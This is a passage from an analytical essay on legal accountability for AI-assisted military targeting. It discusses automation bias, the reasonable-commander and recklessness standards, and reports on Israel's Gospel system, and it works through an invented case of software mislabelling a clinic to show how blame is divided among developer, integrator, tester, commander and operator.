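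*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) examines the duty to verify targets in stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For a building, someone must settle what makes a storehouse a lawful target, whether this building is such a storehouse, and exactly where it is. A check on one stage doesn't correct an error in another. If the software has labelled a clinic an arms store, exact coordinates only make the missile more likely to hit it.

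**The reasonable commander.** Courts judge a commander's decisions, especially those about whether civilian harm would be excessive, by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic destroyed homes across northern Norway as he retreated, because he thought Soviet troops were close behind him. He was wrong, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because the situation as it appeared to him could have justified the decision.

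The test therefore protects honest mistakes only if they are reasonable. A test report that a commander could have read counts as available information, so she can't improve her position by not reading it. But if every commander accepts the software's recommendations, accepting them may start to look reasonable. To avoid this, courts would have to ask what a commander who knew the system's measured record would have done.

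**Recklessness.** A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it without justification, whereas a negligent person fails to see a risk he should have seen. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence was not. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which most lawyers take to exclude recklessness. A commander who recklessly used an untested system might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the International Criminal Court's.

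Automation bias makes recklessness harder to prove. An officer who sincerely believed the software's label was unaware of the risk, so he was at most negligent. More convincing software therefore weakens the criminal case against the people who trusted it. National military law can still punish neglect of duty, and the state still owes reparation if its forces broke the law, even if no individual committed a crime.

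Under the doctrine of **command responsibility**, superiors are liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If an operator approved a strike on a clinic because she honestly thought it was an arms store, she probably committed no war crime, so her commander wouldn't be liable under the doctrine. Software can't count as the subordinate instead, because it can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to base charges on the commander's own decisions, such as using the system where nobody had tested it.

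Criminal law is a poor remedy for the most likely failure, in which several people each trust something a little too much. Responsibility for that failure should fall mainly on the institution, which can respond by changing procedures and disciplining people who neglected their duties.

### Dorsey and Bo on the targeting cycle

A person's approval at the end of the targeting process may come too late to satisfy the duty to verify. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, trace this duty through the procedure American and allied staffs use to develop, approve and assess targets. They argue that software that helps to identify, select and nominate targets can limit people's role in legally important decisions, or even exclude them, and that cognitive bias, system error and speed weaken the oversight that remains. They therefore challenge the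 view that decision support is harmless because it merely assists people.

Their case study is Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023. Their earlier article cites a report that the Israeli army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that one system, the Gospel, could produce more than 100 a day. A rate of 100 a day is 730 times the earlier one, so a staff of the same size would have less than a 700th of the time to review each target. The army presumably assigned more people in wartime, so the ratio doesn't measure how long reviews took.

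Critics of haste also argue that people tend to act even when doing nothing would turn out better, so a long list of targets encourages more strikes. They also question the military theory that the side that decides faster wins. The theory comes from settings such as air combat, and its critics say it doesn't suit fighting in cities, where an officer who waits may see more of what is there.

The legal part of this analysis is the most convincing. Signing off on a target doesn't verify it if nobody verified it earlier. The psychological part is less secure, because Bo and Dorsey hold that speed makes automation bias worse, but experiments on time pressure gave mixed results. The evidence about Gaza also comes largely from unnamed officers whose account the army disputes. But even without automation bias, a short review can fail because there is no time to check a second source.

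### Hearings, training and staffing

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* also warns that speeding up the targeting cycle encourages staff to rely on unverified outputs. Both warnings are expert judgements, but Congress could get measurements by asking the Pentagon how many target nominations reviewers reject, how long they spend on each, and how often they open a source other than the one the software used.

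Official texts mention training more often than any other remedy, but researchers have mainly tested it on students and junior personnel. Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) is about senior decision-makers. It treats automation bias and the displacement of human judgement as two of four complications that AI brings to decisions to wage war. A minister won't be checking labels, so she needs different lessons from an analyst. She should learn to ask in what conditions a system was reliable, what share of its alerts were false, and how many staff it would take to check them.

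Training doesn't help much if the people who should do the checking have gone. Before the Minab strike, teaching staff about automation bias could have achieved little by itself, because the cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team would have left them with almost nobody to refer a doubtful site to.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose training operators, commanders and maintenance staff, and setting standards for what the Pentagon buys. Congress has already provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. If the framework reports results separately for each kind of terrain, a commander could see whether anyone has tested a system on the kind of terrain where she plans to use it.

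### A clinic in a city

An invented case can bring the rules and legal tests together. An army buys software that finds arms stores in drone images. In desert trials, 95 of every 100 buildings it labels as arms stores are arms stores. The army then moves into a city, where the software labels a clinic as an arms store because vans unload crates there at night, but the crates hold medical supplies.

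An operator with three minutes and a single image approves the nomination. The commander, who has had the file since morning, orders the strike that evening, and it kills 20 patients and staff. Nobody had fired from the building, and nothing suggested that its contents were about to move.

| | Knew | Could have learned | Could change | Had time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | That all trials were in the desert, and told the army so in writing | How the software performs on city images | The software and its warnings, but not where the army used it | Months |
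| Integrator | The developer's warning, which he left off the screen | That the city publishes a list of clinics | What the screen showed and which lists the software consulted | Six weeks |
| Testing authority | That its certificate covered only deserts, and that the army was moving | The error rate in the city | Whether the certificate stayed in force, and whether a new trial took place | Six weeks |
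| Commander | That the certificate covered only deserts | What the building was, from a drone flight or the list of clinics | Whether to use the software in the city, how long reviews lasted, and whether to strike | Most of a day |
| Operator | That the software had usually been right in the desert | Very little from one image | Whether to approve this nomination, reject it or refer it upwards | Three minutes |

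The commander deserves the most blame. She knew that nobody had shown that the software worked in cities, she had hours to spare, and one drone flight would probably have revealed the clinic. She almost certainly failed to take feasible precautions. Whether she was reckless depends on whether she recognised the danger, which an inquiry might learn from her messages that day.

The testing authority comes next. Its purpose was to notice this sort of change, and it had six weeks and the power to stop the software's use. It may have assumed that headquarters would ask for a new trial if headquarters wanted one, but that would be a poor excuse, because the authority was supposed to raise the issue without waiting to be asked.

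The integrator's omission was serious too, since the warning couldn't help an operator who never saw it. If he had proposed displaying it and a general had overruled him, most of his blame would pass to the general. The developer did what it most needed to do by giving a clear warning, though it could also have built the warning into the software, where an integrator couldn't so easily leave it out.

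The operator could have referred the nomination upwards, so she bears some responsibility, but she had the least knowledge and the least control. An inquiry should also find out what happened to operators who did refer cases. If their superiors marked them down for slowness, her option to refer was mainly formal.

The army as an institution owes the families an explanation and reparation, whatever it decides about these five. If the army were American, the commander's use of the software outside its tested conditions would breach Directive 3000.09 only if the software counted as part of a weapon system. She would have the same duty to verify the target either way.

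### How the judgement moves when the facts change

Suppose the developer had secretly run a small trial in a city. The software labelled 60 buildings as arms stores, but 24 of them (40%) were something else. The developer then told the army that it had no data on cities.

The developer now shares the heaviest blame with the commander, because it knew of a grave danger and hid it from the people who could act on it. The testing authority is slightly less to blame if it asked for city results and received a false answer, but it could still have run its own trial. The commander is also slightly less to blame. She knew that the software was untested in the city but not that it performed badly there, so recklessness would be harder to prove, though the lack of testing was still reason enough to look at the building.

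Her position would change far more if the developer had invented a good result and the authority had relied on it to certify the software for cities. She could then reasonably have trusted the certificate, as a pilot trusts a maintenance record. She could still be faulted, but only for having most of a day and not using it.

In another version of the original case, the operator has two hours and live video instead of three minutes and one image. The video shows an ambulance arriving and people queuing at the door with children. The operator is now much more to blame, whether she never opened the video or watched it and followed the label anyway. The commander is somewhat less to blame because she had arranged a real check and could expect somebody to carry it out. But she still chose to use untested software, and a subordinate's chance to catch the mistake doesn't make that decision any better.

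The extra time matters only because the operator had more to examine than a single image. With two hours and only that image, she could have done little except refer the case. If she had 40 nominations to clear in those two hours, she would again have only three minutes for each.

### Objections to slower and better-recorded decisions

The most serious objection is that delay also causes deaths. Directive 3000.09 states that minimising failures doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. But the harm from delay varies by case, as rough numbers can show.

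Suppose there is a 40% chance that a building labelled an arms store is not one, and that a mistaken strike would kill 20 civilians. Striking at once would kill eight civilians on average (0.4 × 20). Suppose also that a half-hour drone flight would reveal any mistake, and that if the building is an arms store, there is a one-in-ten chance that fighters will use the weapons in that half hour and kill five people. Waiting would lead to 0.3 deaths on average (0.6 × 0.1 × 5), so the commander should wait.

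If soldiers can see rockets leaving the building, the chance of a mistake may be only 2%, and a half-hour delay may lead to ten deaths. Striking at once would then kill an average of 0.4 civilians by mistake, while waiting would lead to nearly ten deaths. A commander can't decide by such sums alone, since she must also judge whether the harm to any civilians inside would be excessive. But they are a reason for an army to vary its review time with the urgency of the threat. When planners choose fixed targets before a war starts, as at Minab, they can do much of the checking without time pressure.

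Software might also speed up checking. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application with optional AI that searches reports and other data for signs of civilians near a target, which could help with sources that staff have no time to read. The account relies on the company's own demonstration, so a buyer would still need to know how many clinics the tool misses.

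Another objection is that record-keeping becomes a formality. An officer who must tick a box marked "reviewed" 40 times a shift will soon tick it without reviewing anything, and the record will then protect him from blame without protecting the people in the building. Automatic records are harder to fake and take none of his time. A log can show which images he opened and for how long, but not whether he thought about them.

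Somebody also has to review the records. Suppose independent reviewers recheck a random 50 of every 1,000 approvals. If 10% of all approvals are wrong, the sample has only about a 0.5% chance of containing no errors, so reviewers can discover with little work that a system has stopped working in a new city. Sampling is much less useful for finding rare mistakes. If 1% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain no errors about 60% of the time.

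The last objection is that secrecy prevents outsiders from reviewing any of this. The Pentagon has not released its report on Minab, and the Political Declaration calls only for systems to be transparent to a state's own "relevant defense personnel". There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who learned that a model fails at dusk would move launchers then.

But that justifies hiding a system's weak points, not who had the duty to test it or whether they did. A legislature could open the logs and test results to investigators who have security clearance and don't answer to the commanders concerned, and require them to publish who failed in which duty. Families would still have to take the investigators' word for some of it. But they would hear from someone outside the institution that ordered the strike, which the relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 did not get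 from the Navy's own inquiry.
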